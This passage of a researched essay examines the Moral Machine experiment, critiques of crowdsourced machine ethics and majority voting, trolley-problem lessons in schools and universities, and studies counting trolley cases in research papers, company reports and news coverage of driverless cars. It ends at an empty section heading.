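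The figure of 0.49 is a difference between two shares of decisions, so it doesn't measure how many people would save the young. It would be about the same if three quarters of users always spared the young and the rest always spared the old, or if every user spared the young three times out of four. A government would probably want to know which of these was the case.

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) that the design produced some of the ugliest results. On this account, when two groups differ only in occupation or body size, users will choose by that difference because they have nothing else to go on, and the design implies that it matters. This can't be the whole explanation. Users who thought status irrelevant could click at random or always let the car go straight, and their answers would cancel out because the software randomly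 assigned the executive and the homeless person to either side. So at least some users must have preferred the executives. But Jaques may well be right that many of them would never have considered occupation if the site hadn't offered it.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents each. The other 103 of the 233 places in the headline figure each had fewer than 100. The researchers treated each country's nine effects as a profile and used a clustering program to group similar profiles.

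Countries fell into three large clusters. The "Western" cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The "Eastern" one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The "Southern" one combines Latin America with France and various current and former French territories, so the labels are only loosely geographic. Preferences for the young and for people of higher status were weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

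People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. In countries with more economic inequality, users treated executives and homeless people more unequally. The researchers do not claim to know why, but they take such correlations as a sign that the data are reliable despite how they were collected. This is a reasonable argument for trusting the differences between countries, since careless clicking would be unlikely to reproduce a map of world cultures. It gives less reason to trust the overall strength of each preference, because the same sort of person may have been playing in every country.

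### Who played

Roughly 70% of the participants were male, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. People came to the site because of a news story, a friend's post or a video, rather than being selected as part of a sample. The features that made the site spread so well also left the researchers with little control over who used it.

The researchers checked whether the makeup of their sample had skewed the results. Among the 492,921 users who filled in an optional questionnaire, none of six characteristics (age, sex, education, income, politics and religion) reversed the direction of any preference. For the United States, but not the other 129 countries, the researchers also reweighted the answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. As they acknowledge, this method assumes that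 people who played the game think like people of the same age, sex, income and education who didn't.

Their other defence is that the sample probably resembles the tech-savvy people who will be the first to use driverless cars. That may be useful to a company selling the cars, but it is less comforting to pedestrians, who may be of any age and may never have wanted them.

### Advice to policymakers

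Awad and colleagues tell policymakers not to treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences", and they say that public preferences need not be the main basis of policy. In the supplement, they add that they are not suggesting cars should discriminate between people on any of the grounds they tested. They say that a government that gives children no special protection, as Germany's ethics commission proposed in 2017, would need to explain its decision and prepare for a backlash when a car sacrifices a child. They hope the experiment will lead governments to hold proper public consultations.

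Other passages are bolder. The subtitle of the accepted manuscript is "40 Million Decisions and the Path to Universal Machine Ethics". The researchers describe the three strongest preferences as possible "building blocks", and they see a chance to ensure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". These passages are hard to reconcile with the modest advice. A journalist who read only them could fairly report that the public was writing the rules.

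The manuscript also offers little support for its claim of urgency. It describes carmakers and policymakers as "currently struggling with these moral dilemmas", but the only work it cites in that sentence is Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, for the laws of robotics. To support the importance of consensus, the researchers cite Obama's conversation with Ito, whose own laboratory had launched the website.

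### From a poll to a program

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the Moral Machine answers to make decisions. They had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 users. Because people cannot vote in advance on every possible crash, they built a model of each user and counted the models' predictions as votes.

They describe each outcome *x* by 23 numbers, such as how many girls or dogs it involves and whether they are passengers. Voter *i* has a list of weights βᵢ, one for each number, and gives the outcome the score βᵢ·x. The chance that this voter prefers *x* to another outcome *z* is

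Φ(βᵢ·x − βᵢ·z)

where Φ is a curve that equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as *x* pulls ahead. The researchers choose the weights that best fit the voter's actual clicks. Then they average the weights over all 1.3 million voters, so that if one voter gives a feature a weight of 2 and another gives it 1, together they give it 1.5. In a crash, the car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest. It would do this only after every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and the law had not settled the matter.

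The researchers prove that, in this model, the winner picked by averaging also wins under a wide range of common voting rules. They also compared the average voter with a full vote of the million individual models it replaced. The two agreed in 98.2% of 3,000 test cases with two possible outcomes, and in 95.1% with ten.

These percentages show that the summary matches the models, but the researchers had no way to check whether it matches what the real voters would have chosen together. In a simulation with 20 voters, the system found the right winner 84.3% of the time when it knew 30 choices per voter, and 92.4% when it knew 100. The real voters had made about 14 choices each. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out over a million people, which is plausible for random mistakes. They also admit that the choice of features is contentious, because it includes things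 like gender and profession but leaves out the probability and degree of harm.

Some of the researchers were applying the same method to a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, which has to decide where to send donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. This seems a much better use of the idea, since the voters know the problem and are affected by the results.

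Averaging also gives a minority less influence the more it disagrees with the majority, which is when it most needs protection. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, imagine a population of two groups, each in full agreement internally. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The average is an arrow between them, and the closer it lies to the majority's arrow, the fewer disputes the minority wins. By their formula, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of the disputed cases if its arrow is at right angles to the majority's, but only one in eight if the angle is 150 degrees.

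The problem gets worse if people answer strategically. The majority can exaggerate its views to cancel out the minority's, and Feffer and colleagues show that whenever the two groups settle into stable strategies, the majority wins every dispute. They argue that the problem would remain even if opinions within each group varied, as they do in real groups. One alternative is to pick a voter at random and do what that voter wants, which gives nobody a reason to lie but means that a person could die because of one randomly chosen voter's opinions.

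### Popular and justified

A fair vote could still produce an unjust rule. A reporter for The Outline's *What would the average human do?* asked Ariel Procaccia, one of the computer scientists behind the voting system, whether it would kill a homeless person or someone who isn't homeless. The system would kill the homeless person. The law professor James Grimmelmann told the reporter that crowdsourcing makes AI "ethical or unethical in the same way that large numbers of people are". *Machine Ethics* compares the method to a school curriculum that tells children to imitate the majority, which no parent would accept as moral education.

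Procaccia replied that the system was a "proof of concept" and not ready for use, and that democracy works overall even though people sometimes make decisions we disagree with. In the paper, he and his colleagues argue that philosophers have not agreed on the right principles after centuries of debate, so society's opinion is the best available approximation. They would let lawmakers add firm principles over time and use the vote only where those principles don't settle the question. They also quote the hope that individual moral mistakes will cancel out when many people's views are combined. Averaging might cancel out random mistakes, but it won't remove a prejudice that most voters share. Jaques points out that actual democracies don't leave everything to majorities, which is why the US Constitution protects minorities.

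The Moral Machine team had a different reply. Awad and Dsouza write that they were not prescribing the use of the data to train real cars, and only wanted to start a conversation that would include philosophers. This is less persuasive because Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan also co-wrote the voting paper, which concludes that the system can arguably make "credible" decisions. They could answer that showing how to build something is not the same as recommending it, but it is understandable that critics missed the distinction.

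Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan make the team's better argument for consulting the public in *The moral psychology of AI and the ethical opt-out problem*. Even if philosophers found the best possible program, they argue, it would do no good if people disliked it and refused to use the cars. This is a good reason to find out what people think and to explain an unpopular rule carefully, but not a reason to adopt a popular one. The evidence for refusal also comes mainly from the surveys about sacrificing passengers. Nobody has shown that people would stay out of a car because it treats executives and homeless people alike. Pedestrians, unlike buyers, also cannot opt out of sharing the road with the car.

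Jaques has a deeper objection, that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A driver who swerves away from a child and hits an old man has made one terrible choice, but if every car follows that rule, old people face extra danger wherever they go. She imagines a supermarket car park where children run about safely and the elderly are "almost certain to be run over". She exaggerates, since the rule would apply only when a car could no longer avoid hitting someone, which does not happen constantly in car parks. But her point doesn't depend on this example. She asks how a rule would affect people's lives if every car followed it, a question the website's 13 separate crashes do not prompt anyone to consider. Her question also suggests remedies that the website could not offer, such as better crossings, guardrails and clearer sightlines.

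One compromise is to treat public opinion as evidence that must also pass other tests. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* proposes that a preference should shape policy only if it is widely held, survives screening for bias and has strong support from several ethical theories. The preference for saving more people might pass, but the one for saving executives presumably would not. This answers the objection fairly well, though it makes the result depend more on the ethical theories than on the 40 million decisions.

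Jaques also complains that the experiment "now drives the discussion about the ethics of AVs" (autonomous vehicles), because Nature published it and it went viral. Its influence lasted, and researchers have since put the same scenarios to language models. A list of publications by Rahwan's later employer, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in *Sample Project*, gives a rough idea of what the press liked. It has 33 media items for the Science surveys, 16 for the Nature paper, four for the voting system, and none for a 2019 paper by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan on why engineers should care about the ethics of driverless cars. The institute lists only selected coverage, so the numbers can't show what the press would have covered otherwise. The site's popularity led Jaques to consider whether somebody could make a game about road rules and street design that was as much fun to play.

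## The trolley problem in lessons and university courses

The Moral Machine suited teachers because it was free, took little preparation and gave pupils a result to argue about. Ranzetta (2016) posted an activity based on it on 5 December, less than six months after the site opened, for a group that supplies lessons on personal finance. Pupils looked up which groups they had tended to save and tried to justify their choices. Then they imagined being a programmer at a self-driving car company. The last question was whether their attitude to the cars had changed since the start of the lesson.

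Many similar lessons are online. They show what teachers can pick up and use, but not how many of them do.

### What pupils do

Ethics courses used the trolley problem long before it entered public debate about machine ethics. Michael Sandel's *Justice*, a Harvard course that anyone can watch online, opens with the philosophers' version. Sandel has the audience vote on the trolley driver's choice and then on the footbridge case, and asks people who changed their minds to explain why.

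*Self-Driving Cars & Consequentialism*, by Sykes, describes part of a compulsory ethics course for ninth-graders, who are about 14. In a unit on judging actions by their consequences, pupils meet the original trolley problem and then play the Moral Machine, which Sykes added to make the scenario more realistic. They answer reflection questions and finish by discussing questions of their own. The driverless car crash is one example in a course that covers several ethical theories.

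In a tenth-grade literacy lesson from Open Up Resources, the teacher projects the Moral Machine's scenarios, the class votes on each one, and the pupils then read a text about what ethics is. Sacred Heart's *The 91st Street Moral Machine* describes a lesson that a religion teacher and a computing teacher planned together to show how logic and morality relate to code.

Some of the materials oversell the crash dilemma. PLATO's *The Ethics of Self-Driving Cars 2*, a high-school lesson from a philosophy education group, calls driverless cars a "real-world corollary" of trolley problems. The Australian Digital Technologies Hub's *AI ethics* tells pupils that the Moral Machine is "more than a thought experiment", because people will still die on the roads even if self-driving cars become common. Those deaths will happen, but they don't imply that a car chose between victims. A pupil could easily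 conclude that every fatal crash involves such a choice.

Other lessons spend less time on the dilemma. University of Colorado Boulder's *Driven by AI* is a unit of about five hours in which pupils learn how the cars drive themselves, read a short story containing a dilemma and discuss other ethical issues. At the end, each pupil makes a video advertisement or public service announcement giving their view of the cars. The university also lists the website as a separate activity, *Moral Machine*, and warns that it may disturb younger students.

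### The other MIT curriculum

The MIT Media Lab, where Rahwan's group built the Moral Machine, also produced *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Middle School Students* (Payne, 2019). Its eight activities take about 13 hours in total, and none is about a trolley case.

In one of Payne's activities, pupils write an algorithm for making the "best" peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They compare answers and find that "best" can mean tastiest, tidiest or prettiest. Next they list everybody with an interest in the sandwich, such as parents, dentists and the grocer, and draw a grid showing what each wants from it. This is a lesson in specification, though Payne doesn't call it that. The longest activity, at about four hours, applies the same grid to YouTube's recommendation algorithm, and pupils design a new version on paper. When Payne taught the material to 10- to 14-year-olds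 in a week-long summer course, one pupil already thought the existing algorithm was there "to get us to see more ads," Anderson reports in *MIT developed a course to teach tweens about the ethics of AI*.

Another activity, which takes about three hours, teaches pupils about reliability. They train a program to tell cats from dogs without knowing that their set of pictures is biased. The program recognises cats better than dogs, and once pupils find out why, they can choose new pictures and retrain it. In the Moral Machine, users judge 13 brake failures in a row without examining what caused them.

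### Programming exercises

University computing courses can ask students to program the decision themselves. Peck's *Ethical Reflection Modules for CS 1* collects exercises for beginners at Bucknell University in Pennsylvania. In one, students represent a person in code so that driverless cars can make life-or-death decisions. In another, they program a disaster-relief robot to choose whom to save first. Both closely resemble the trolley problem, but Peck also asks which characteristics of people should be left out of the code, a question the Moral Machine's designers had settled before anyone visited the site. Other exercises cover filtering job applications by grades and checking visitors' personal details without excluding people the programmer didn't think of.

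The *We Are AI* course starts its AI ethics module with a five-minute trolley video and ten minutes of discussion. In spring 2025, OpenDSA, an online computing textbook, was still sending students to the Moral Machine website, which had by then been a teaching aid for more than eight years. The link came after material that included a professional code of ethics and eight key questions for students to ask about their own software.

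### What the syllabus audits counted

Several research teams have collected syllabuses and sorted their contents into topics. None of the four audits compared below has a category for trolley cases, so they don't measure how much of AI ethics teaching the trolley problem takes up.

The best-known audit, *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2020), covered 115 courses on technology ethics in general, drawn from a list to which instructors had added their own syllabuses. It sorted the course contents into 15 topics, including philosophy and professional ethics. Garrett, Beard and Fiesler looked at AI more closely in a second study, *More Than “If Time Allows”*, which examined 31 standalone AI ethics courses at 22 American universities. Two researchers read the syllabuses, agreed on a set of categories and recorded which courses covered each one.

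Bias was the most common topic, covered in 87% of the courses. "Automation and robots" came second with 71%, the figure most likely to mislead because the category is so broad. It includes the decisions that self-driving cars must make, for which the researchers cite the Moral Machine website, but also job losses, autonomous weapons, robot rights and whether people would find meaning in a life without work. A course on self-driving trucks and unemployment would count toward the 71% even if it never mentioned crashes. Trolley cases could also appear under philosophy and morality (45%), although only two syllabuses named traditional ethical theories such as utilitarianism.

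The other audits used software to analyse the wording of syllabuses. Javed, Nasir and colleagues (2022), in *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, looked for words that tend to occur together in 166 syllabuses from around the world and found five topics besides course administration. "Robot" is among the top ten words for the philosophy topic, but "trolley", "safety" and "reliability" don't make the top ten for any topic. This is weak evidence of how many courses used the trolley problem, because a word that appeared once in every syllabus could still fall outside the top ten. Hooper and Lunn (2024), in *Exploring AI Ethics Syllabi Through NLP Cluster Analysis*, took a similar approach to 45 syllabuses, comparing them across departments and from before and after ChatGPT's release.

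Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025), in *AI Ethics Education in India*, searched 3,395 computing syllabuses from leading Indian engineering institutions and found AI ethics in only 75. One topic they counted, "AI safety and robustness", appears in 16% of the 75, or about 12 courses, and covers reliability, resistance to deliberate attacks and ways to let a system learn safely by trial and error. Hooper (2026), in *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, sorted the topics of 24 recent courses into four broad groups: foundations, practical guidance, present-day issues and the distant future. A driverless-car dilemma could plausibly fit under foundations, present-day issues or the distant future.

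| Audit | Courses | Most common content | Trolley cases | Safety or reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garrett and colleagues | 31 on AI ethics, United States | Bias (87%), automation and robots (71%), law and policy (55%) | No separate count | No separate count |
| Javed and colleagues | 166 on AI ethics, worldwide | Media and society | No separate count | No separate count |
| Mittal and colleagues | 75 computing courses with some AI ethics, India | Privacy, law and data (42%), accountability and policy (32%) | No separate count | 16% |
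| Hooper | 24 on AI ethics, 2023–2025 | Present-day issues (127 of 285 coded topics) | No separate count | No separate count |

These audits are not fully independent, because Garrett and colleagues took some of their courses from the list used in the 2020 study, and Javed and colleagues took 123 of their 166 from a later version of that list. Instructors who post their syllabuses online may also differ from those who don't. And a syllabus entry such as "ethics of autonomous vehicles, week 6" could mean an hour on the tunnel dilemma or on sensor failures.

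So the audits can neither support nor refute the claim that the trolley problem dominates AI ethics teaching. They do rule out the extreme claim that it displaced every other topic, since nearly nine in ten of the American courses covered bias. They are less reassuring about safety, because only the Indian audit gives a figure for it, and that figure is low. But even if safety gets too little time, the trolley problem is not the obvious cause, since bias, privacy and law also take up time and the audits show that these topics are common.

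Researchers could easily improve on this by searching the same syllabuses and reading lists for "trolley" and "Moral Machine", then asking the instructors how many minutes they spent on these topics.

### A week of trolley cases at Lowell

Furey and Martin's *Introducing Ethical Thinking about Autonomous Vehicles into an AI Course* describes what happened when a philosopher and a computer scientist added the trolley problem to an AI course at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. The ethics module took one week and consisted of two days of lectures and exercises, a required discussion of ethics in each final project, and one exam question.

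The lecturers introduced utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the best balance of happiness over unhappiness for everyone affected. Most students agreed that a driver may kill one person to save five, and that a car should choose the least harmful option. Pairs of students then worked through eight crashes on a handout modelled on the Moral Machine. Everybody chose to save a busload of children over a busload of elderly people on their way to a casino, and a few pointed out that the elderly people were gamblers.

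A more useful example was a crash in which the car had to hit either a passenger wearing a seatbelt or one without, and 16 of 20 pairs chose to hit the one without. But a seatbelt makes people more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm should aim for the person wearing one. Many students objected that this would punish people for being careful. They had found a reason to doubt the theory they had just accepted, and the lecturers could suggest that justice matters as well as harm.

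This is a good argument for teaching with trolley cases. A well-chosen case, such as Foot's hospital case, sets two principles against each other, and students have to work out which one they believe. The exercise takes a few minutes, and at Lowell it started a lively debate. The casino bus case is much less useful for teaching because it varies only who the victims are. Like most of the Moral Machine's comparisons, it shows whom students would rather save but gives them little help in working out why.

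In the exam, 62 of the 63 students correctly explained the trolley problem with a diagram. Furey and Martin count this among the good results they got from a small amount of time. It shows that students remember the story, which has some value, but it doesn't show that they became better at noticing ethical problems in software, or that a week on another topic would have taught them less.

The final projects are more informative. A team that had trained a program to play Battleship, which learns partly by trying unfamiliar strategies, asked whether that would be acceptable if a similar program were directing a search party and sent it away from the missing person. Others wrote about drone attacks, weapons design and whether an automatic fact-checker should show its reasoning. After a week of crash dilemmas, these students evidently still didn't think ethics was only about crashes. The assignment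 probably deserves much of the credit, since it required everyone to discuss the ethics of their own project, and Furey and Martin admit that students didn't connect their answers to utilitarianism.

### What future engineers might learn from it

Critics of teaching with the trolley problem worry about how it shapes students who will go on to build these systems. If ethics enters the lesson only when the brakes have failed, everything before that moment looks like ordinary engineering, including how fast the car was going, how the company tested the brakes, and whether anyone could have stopped the car. An engineer who learned ethics this way might expect moral questions only in rare emergencies and overlook them in routine test results.

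This is plausible, but the damage the lesson does must depend on what else students are taught. At Lowell, the rest of the AI course taught students that programs act on imperfect information, which Furey and Martin acknowledge the trolley problem leaves out. Sykes's pupils had a whole course on ethics. The danger is greater when a course has little time for ethics. Of the 75 Indian courses that covered AI ethics, 60% gave it a single session, so a teacher who spent that session on whom a car should hit would have no time for anything else. Mittal and colleagues don't report how many teachers did this.

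Furey and Martin worry instead that their teaching of utilitarianism may have strengthened a habit whose limits they meant to show. AI programs commonly maximise a single score, like the reward in a driverless car's planning, which is already close to utilitarianism, and the lessons gave students a respectable name for this. Some students had at least begun to see one limit, because they were unsure how to apply the theory when outcomes were merely probable. A teacher could use the second half of the lesson to explore that problem by revealing, once the class has voted on whether to hit the child or the wall, that the object the car detected is only probably a child, and asking how fast the car should have been going.

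## How often news articles, research papers and company reports discuss it

None of the syllabus audits counted trolley cases, but Martinho, Herber and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found references to the trolley problem in more than half of 238 research papers on the ethics of driverless cars (*Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, 2021). They found no trolley cases of the kind scholars describe in 86 documents from 29 companies with permits to test automated cars in California. News coverage is harder to assess because the main studies of it have no category for trolley cases, though their other categories give some idea of how common such cases could have been.

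### Research papers

Martinho and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and Google Scholar for combinations such as "driverless" with "ethics" or "self driving" with "moral". They looked only at the first five pages of Google Scholar results, from 2015 to 2020. They ended up with 195 theoretical papers and 43 empirical ones. Most of the papers that referred to the trolley problem were theoretical essays.

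This is the best evidence in any of the counts that the trolley problem dominated something. The same literature covers privacy, accountability, sustainability and human control, so it is striking that one puzzle turns up in over half of it. But a reference may be a single sentence, and a paper arguing that the trolley problem has nothing to do with real cars also counts. Martinho and colleagues cite several scholars who think the topic is overstated and want ethicists to work on something else. Critics like Basl and Behrends add to the very total they complain about. (They could fairly reply that a paper spent rebutting the trolley problem is still a paper not written about anything else.)

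The sample also depends on the search terms. An engineer measuring how often lidar misses pedestrians at night has no reason to write "ethics" or "moral", so the search would exclude that paper. A topic that appears in half of the ethics papers could therefore be rare in research on self-driving cars as a whole. The review gives only one figure for the whole period, so it can't show whether the trolley problem's share was rising or falling by 2020.

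One of the review's main findings is that scholars and companies both give priority to safety, but they agree partly because the same label covers different concerns. The researchers sorted the material into 21 ethical issues, adapted from a list of those in published AI guidelines, and put crash dilemmas under "safety and cybersecurity". Scholars writing about safety mostly debated what a car should do in an extreme situation, often whom it should hit, while companies mostly explained how they would avoid hitting anyone.

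### Company reports

In June 2020, 66 companies had permits to test automated cars on California's roads with a safety driver, and two had permits to test without one. Martinho and colleagues asked the companies for their business and technical reports from the previous five years and searched their websites for more. They used only documents they could save as PDF files, which excluded blog posts and ordinary web pages. They found such documents for 29 companies. They read and sorted the documents, then ran keyword searches to check the sorting.

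The companies do write about rare and dangerous situations, which they call "edge cases", but mainly to explain how they test for them. General Motors describes software that marks an area as unknown when something blocks the view, and adjusts the driving to suit. Intel's Mobileye writes in one document that a car passing a parked vehicle should go slowly enough to avoid a child who runs out from behind it. As in a trolley case, the decision concerns a child in the road, but the car makes it several seconds earlier, while it can still protect everybody.

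Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles that carry no people, came closest to describing a trolley case. It wrote in its 2018 safety report that in an unavoidable collision the vehicle could put the safety of people and occupied vehicles ahead of its own contents. Martinho and colleagues don't count this as a moral dilemma, and probably few people would argue for protecting the contents instead.

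The company reports also differ on who should have the final decision. AutoX said that remote operators could correct or override the software's decisions, while Mercedes-Benz and Intel seemed to leave the final decision to the vehicle. Both approaches are risky, because a remote operator may not understand what is happening around the car, and the car's software may misinterpret the situation and disregard a correction from someone who understands it.

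The researchers warn that companies write these documents for investors, customers and regulators. After the headlines Mercedes-Benz got in 2016, a company lawyer would presumably delete any sentence about choosing victims. So the absence of trolley cases from the reports doesn't show that engineers and managers never discussed them, but the reports provide no evidence that they did. Martinho and colleagues name the Moral Machine paper among the works whose claims about companies' struggles "lack proper substantiation".

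None of the company reports addressed fairness, non-discrimination or justice. Every journey raises questions of fairness, such as how much room a car should give a cyclist and how much danger it may shift onto someone else by doing so. The trolley problem did not cause the companies to neglect these questions.

### News about the ethics of AI

Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020), in *AI in the headlines*, looked at news coverage of AI ethics in general. In October 2018 they searched a news database for English-language articles in which a term such as "artificial intelligence" appeared within two words of a term such as "ethics" or "moral". After they removed duplicates, broadcast transcripts and off-topic articles, 254 remained, all from 2014 to 2018 and about half from 2018.

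The researchers recorded every ethical issue each article raised. Prejudice was the most common, in 57 articles, followed by privacy (55), transparency (45) and job losses (39). Safety was tenth, with 19. Most articles discussed AI in general, but driverless cars were the most common specific technology, discussed in 53 articles, compared with 30 for autonomous weapons.

The study had no code for trolley cases, but the 53 articles on driverless cars give a rough upper limit of 21% of the sample. The true figure is probably well below that, since an article could mention driverless cars in a list of examples or discuss who pays after a crash. Some articles did contain the dilemma. Ouchchy and colleagues quote a 2014 Financial Times article in which a car can escape an oncoming lorry only by swerving into a group of pedestrians. The article calls for a public discussion of what the car should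 do.

So trolley cases did not dominate this set of articles, but the search would have missed many of the articles most likely to contain them. It found only articles with "artificial intelligence" and "ethics" within two words of each other, and a story headlined with a question about whether your car should kill you may use neither term. The upper limit therefore applies only to articles explicitly presented as being about the ethics of AI, and most of the Mercedes-Benz stories were not.

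Only 28 of the 254 articles in the sample mentioned any ethical theory or set of principles. Utilitarianism appeared eight times and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics seven times. These counts are weak evidence of how common crash dilemmas were, because a reporter can describe one without naming a theory, but they suggest that readers rarely encountered the philosophical argument behind the trolley problem.

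A newer and much larger count starts in the months before ChatGPT appeared and continues into the years after. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out those that reported harms or risks from AI, summarise them and sort them into seven categories. This left 12,385 articles. On 300 examples that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model's sorting closely matched theirs.

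Of the American articles, 37% covered social, economic and environmental harms, 31% covered deliberate misuse, and 20% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. An article could count in more than one of the seven categories, none of which is specifically about driverless cars or moral dilemmas.

The difference between this 20% and the 7% of articles that mentioned safety in the earlier study does not show that safety got more attention after dilemmas went out of fashion, because the two studies classified issues differently. Ouchchy and colleagues used 75 narrow codes, whereas Allaham and colleagues used seven broad categories. The later study's safety category covers both a chatbot whose guardrails break easily and the loss of human control over civilisation. The samples also differ in what they leave out, because the later team could download only about a sixth of the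 articles it had identified, and paywalls kept out many of the rest.

### News about driverless cars

Studies of news about driverless cars avoid part of this problem, since they include articles whether or not the writer thought of the subject as ethics. In research commissioned by the French transport ministry, Lesteven and Thébert (2022, *Who cares about AVs?*) collected 2,236 articles that six French national newspapers published between 2012 and November 2017. They added about 2,600 articles from a wider range of publications and 43,363 tweets, all from the following five months.

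The researchers used software to find terms that often appeared in prominent places, such as titles and introductory paragraphs, then sorted these terms into themes instead of choosing categories in advance. The eight themes included safety, sustainable mobility, governance and the vehicle as a product, but not ethics. The most common theme by far was "stakeholders", which mostly meant named companies such as Google, Tesla and Uber. It appeared in nearly nine out of ten articles in the later set. Safety appeared in half of the newspaper articles from 2017.

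An article could discuss a crash dilemma in its sixth paragraph without adding to the list of themes, and two technology websites in the sample did occasionally write about ethical problems. The absence of an ethics theme suggests that ethical vocabulary was uncommon in the places where editors indicate what they think an article is about.

Fewer than 2% of the French tweets expressed an opinion, and most shared links to articles. The debates about driverless vehicles that Lesteven and Thébert describe concerned speed limits, rail strikes and the future of local train lines.

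In Germany, Schwarz and Faj (2025), in *Public versus individual autonomous mobility*, coded 503 articles published between January 2018 and February 2023. They included an article only if at least half of it was about automated driving, which excluded passing mentions. "Ethical problems" was one of the 14 kinds of risk they coded. They don't give its share separately, but they included it in their main analysis, which was limited to features that appeared in at least 5% of articles. So at least 26 articles raised an ethical problem, though not necessarily about whom a car should hit.

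The researchers then used software to group articles with similar features. Neutral stories about traffic and business made up 37%, stories about the benefits of the technology 34%, and stories about safety and governance concerns 29%. Ethical problems were most prominent in the last group, whose headlines included one about a "robot car" killing a woman and another that read "Robots, ethics and responsibility".

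These shares vary widely by type of newspaper and vehicle. Articles about safety and governance concerns made up 54% of coverage in the national press but 25% in regional papers, which supplied most of the sample. The figure was 8% for articles about automated buses and other public transport, and 41% for articles about private cars or automated driving in general. Since the choice of newspaper can double the figure even under the same coding rules, small differences between studies that used different rules don't mean much.

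Schwarz and Faj set out to extend an earlier German study of 359 articles from five major news outlets, published between May 2017 and October 2018. In the earlier study, articles about technology, traffic and business leaned towards optimistic arguments, while those about ethics or safety leaned towards pessimistic ones. Crash dilemmas may explain the pessimism in the ethics articles, but worries about jobs or surveillance could also explain it. Headlines were more negative in the two weeks after an accident. Safety was both the most commonly mentioned risk (18% of articles) and the most commonly mentioned benefit (27%).

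The most recent of these studies is *Autonomous Vehicles. A media coverage analysis* (Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann, 2026), produced jointly by the European Commission and the European Parliament's research service. It examined 2,921 articles published in 2024 and 2025 on popular news sites across the European Union, using software to look for 14 frames, or ways of presenting the subject. Morality accounted for 0.2%, which would be about six articles, and fairness and equality for 0.3%. The most common frames were "capacity and resources" (20%), which includes what the technology can do, and "security and defence" (13.2%).

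None of the ten largest groups of similar stories is about crash dilemmas. They include Tesla's robotaxi launch, Waymo's expansion, investigations into Tesla's Autopilot, attacks on Waymo cars during protests in Los Angeles and trials on German roads. If reporters first took up the dilemmas partly because they lacked real driverless cars to write about, this is roughly what one would expect once the cars arrived. Confirming this would require a figure from 2015 or 2016 produced by the same method.

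The 0.2% figure is also less reliable than it looks. The software only counted articles with a search term in the title or roughly the first 300 characters, so it missed those that mentioned driverless cars only later. It could also have classed a crash dilemma as "security and defence", which in this report covers danger to other road users. Damjanovski and colleagues also searched the same articles for values, and found "universalism", which includes concern for the welfare of all people, in 82.5% of them. The share of articles that appear to raise moral concerns therefore depends heavily on the label used. The safest reading is that few articles presented driverless cars mainly as a moral question.

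### Why the figures differ so much

| Study | Texts | How they were chosen | Trolley cases | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Martinho and colleagues, papers | 238 | A term for the cars plus "ethics" or "moral" | Mentioned in more than half | Leading issue, but includes crash dilemmas |
| Martinho and colleagues, companies | 86 documents | California test permit, PDF available | None of the scholars' kind | Addressed by more companies than any other issue |
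| Ouchchy and colleagues | 254 news articles, 2014–2018 | A term for AI close to "ethics" or "moral" | No count, but driverless cars in 21% | 7% |
| Allaham and colleagues | 12,385 news articles, 2022–2024 | Reported a harm or risk from AI | No count | 20% in the United States |
| Lesteven and Thébert | 2,236 newspaper articles, 2012–2017 | A term for automated vehicles | No count, and no ethics theme | About half in 2017 |
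| Schwarz and Faj | 503 news articles, 2018–2023 | Automated driving as the main subject | No count, but some ethical problem in at least 5% | 29%, including governance |
| Damjanovski and colleagues | 2,921 news articles, 2024–2025 | A term for the cars near the start | No count, but morality frame 0.2% | 13.2% security and defence, 6.1% health and safety |

Most of the gap between "more than half" and 0.2% could come from how the researchers chose the texts, rather than from a difference between scholars and journalists. The papers were included because they were about ethics, and the European articles because they were about vehicles. A fair comparison would measure the share of news articles about the ethics of driverless cars that contain a trolley case. That share might also be more than half, but these studies can't settle it.

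The news studies show a similar gap on safety, which appears in half of the French articles, while the "health and safety" frame accounts for only 6.1% of the European ones. Differences in method probably explain at least part of this gap. Lesteven and Thébert recorded a theme if any of its terms came up, and found about five themes per article, whereas a frame is supposed to capture an article's perspective. A report on a robotaxi launch with one sentence about an accident would count for safety under the French method but quite possibly not under the European one.

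Even so, the news studies agree that companies and their products supply much of the coverage of driverless cars, and that accidents produce sudden bursts of concern. Nothing in them suggests that trolley cases took up most news about the cars or about the ethics of AI. If the trolley problem dominated any news coverage, it was in articles about the ethics of driverless cars, which none of these studies examines separately. The claim that it dominated is reasonably well supported for research papers.

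### Whether other topics lost out

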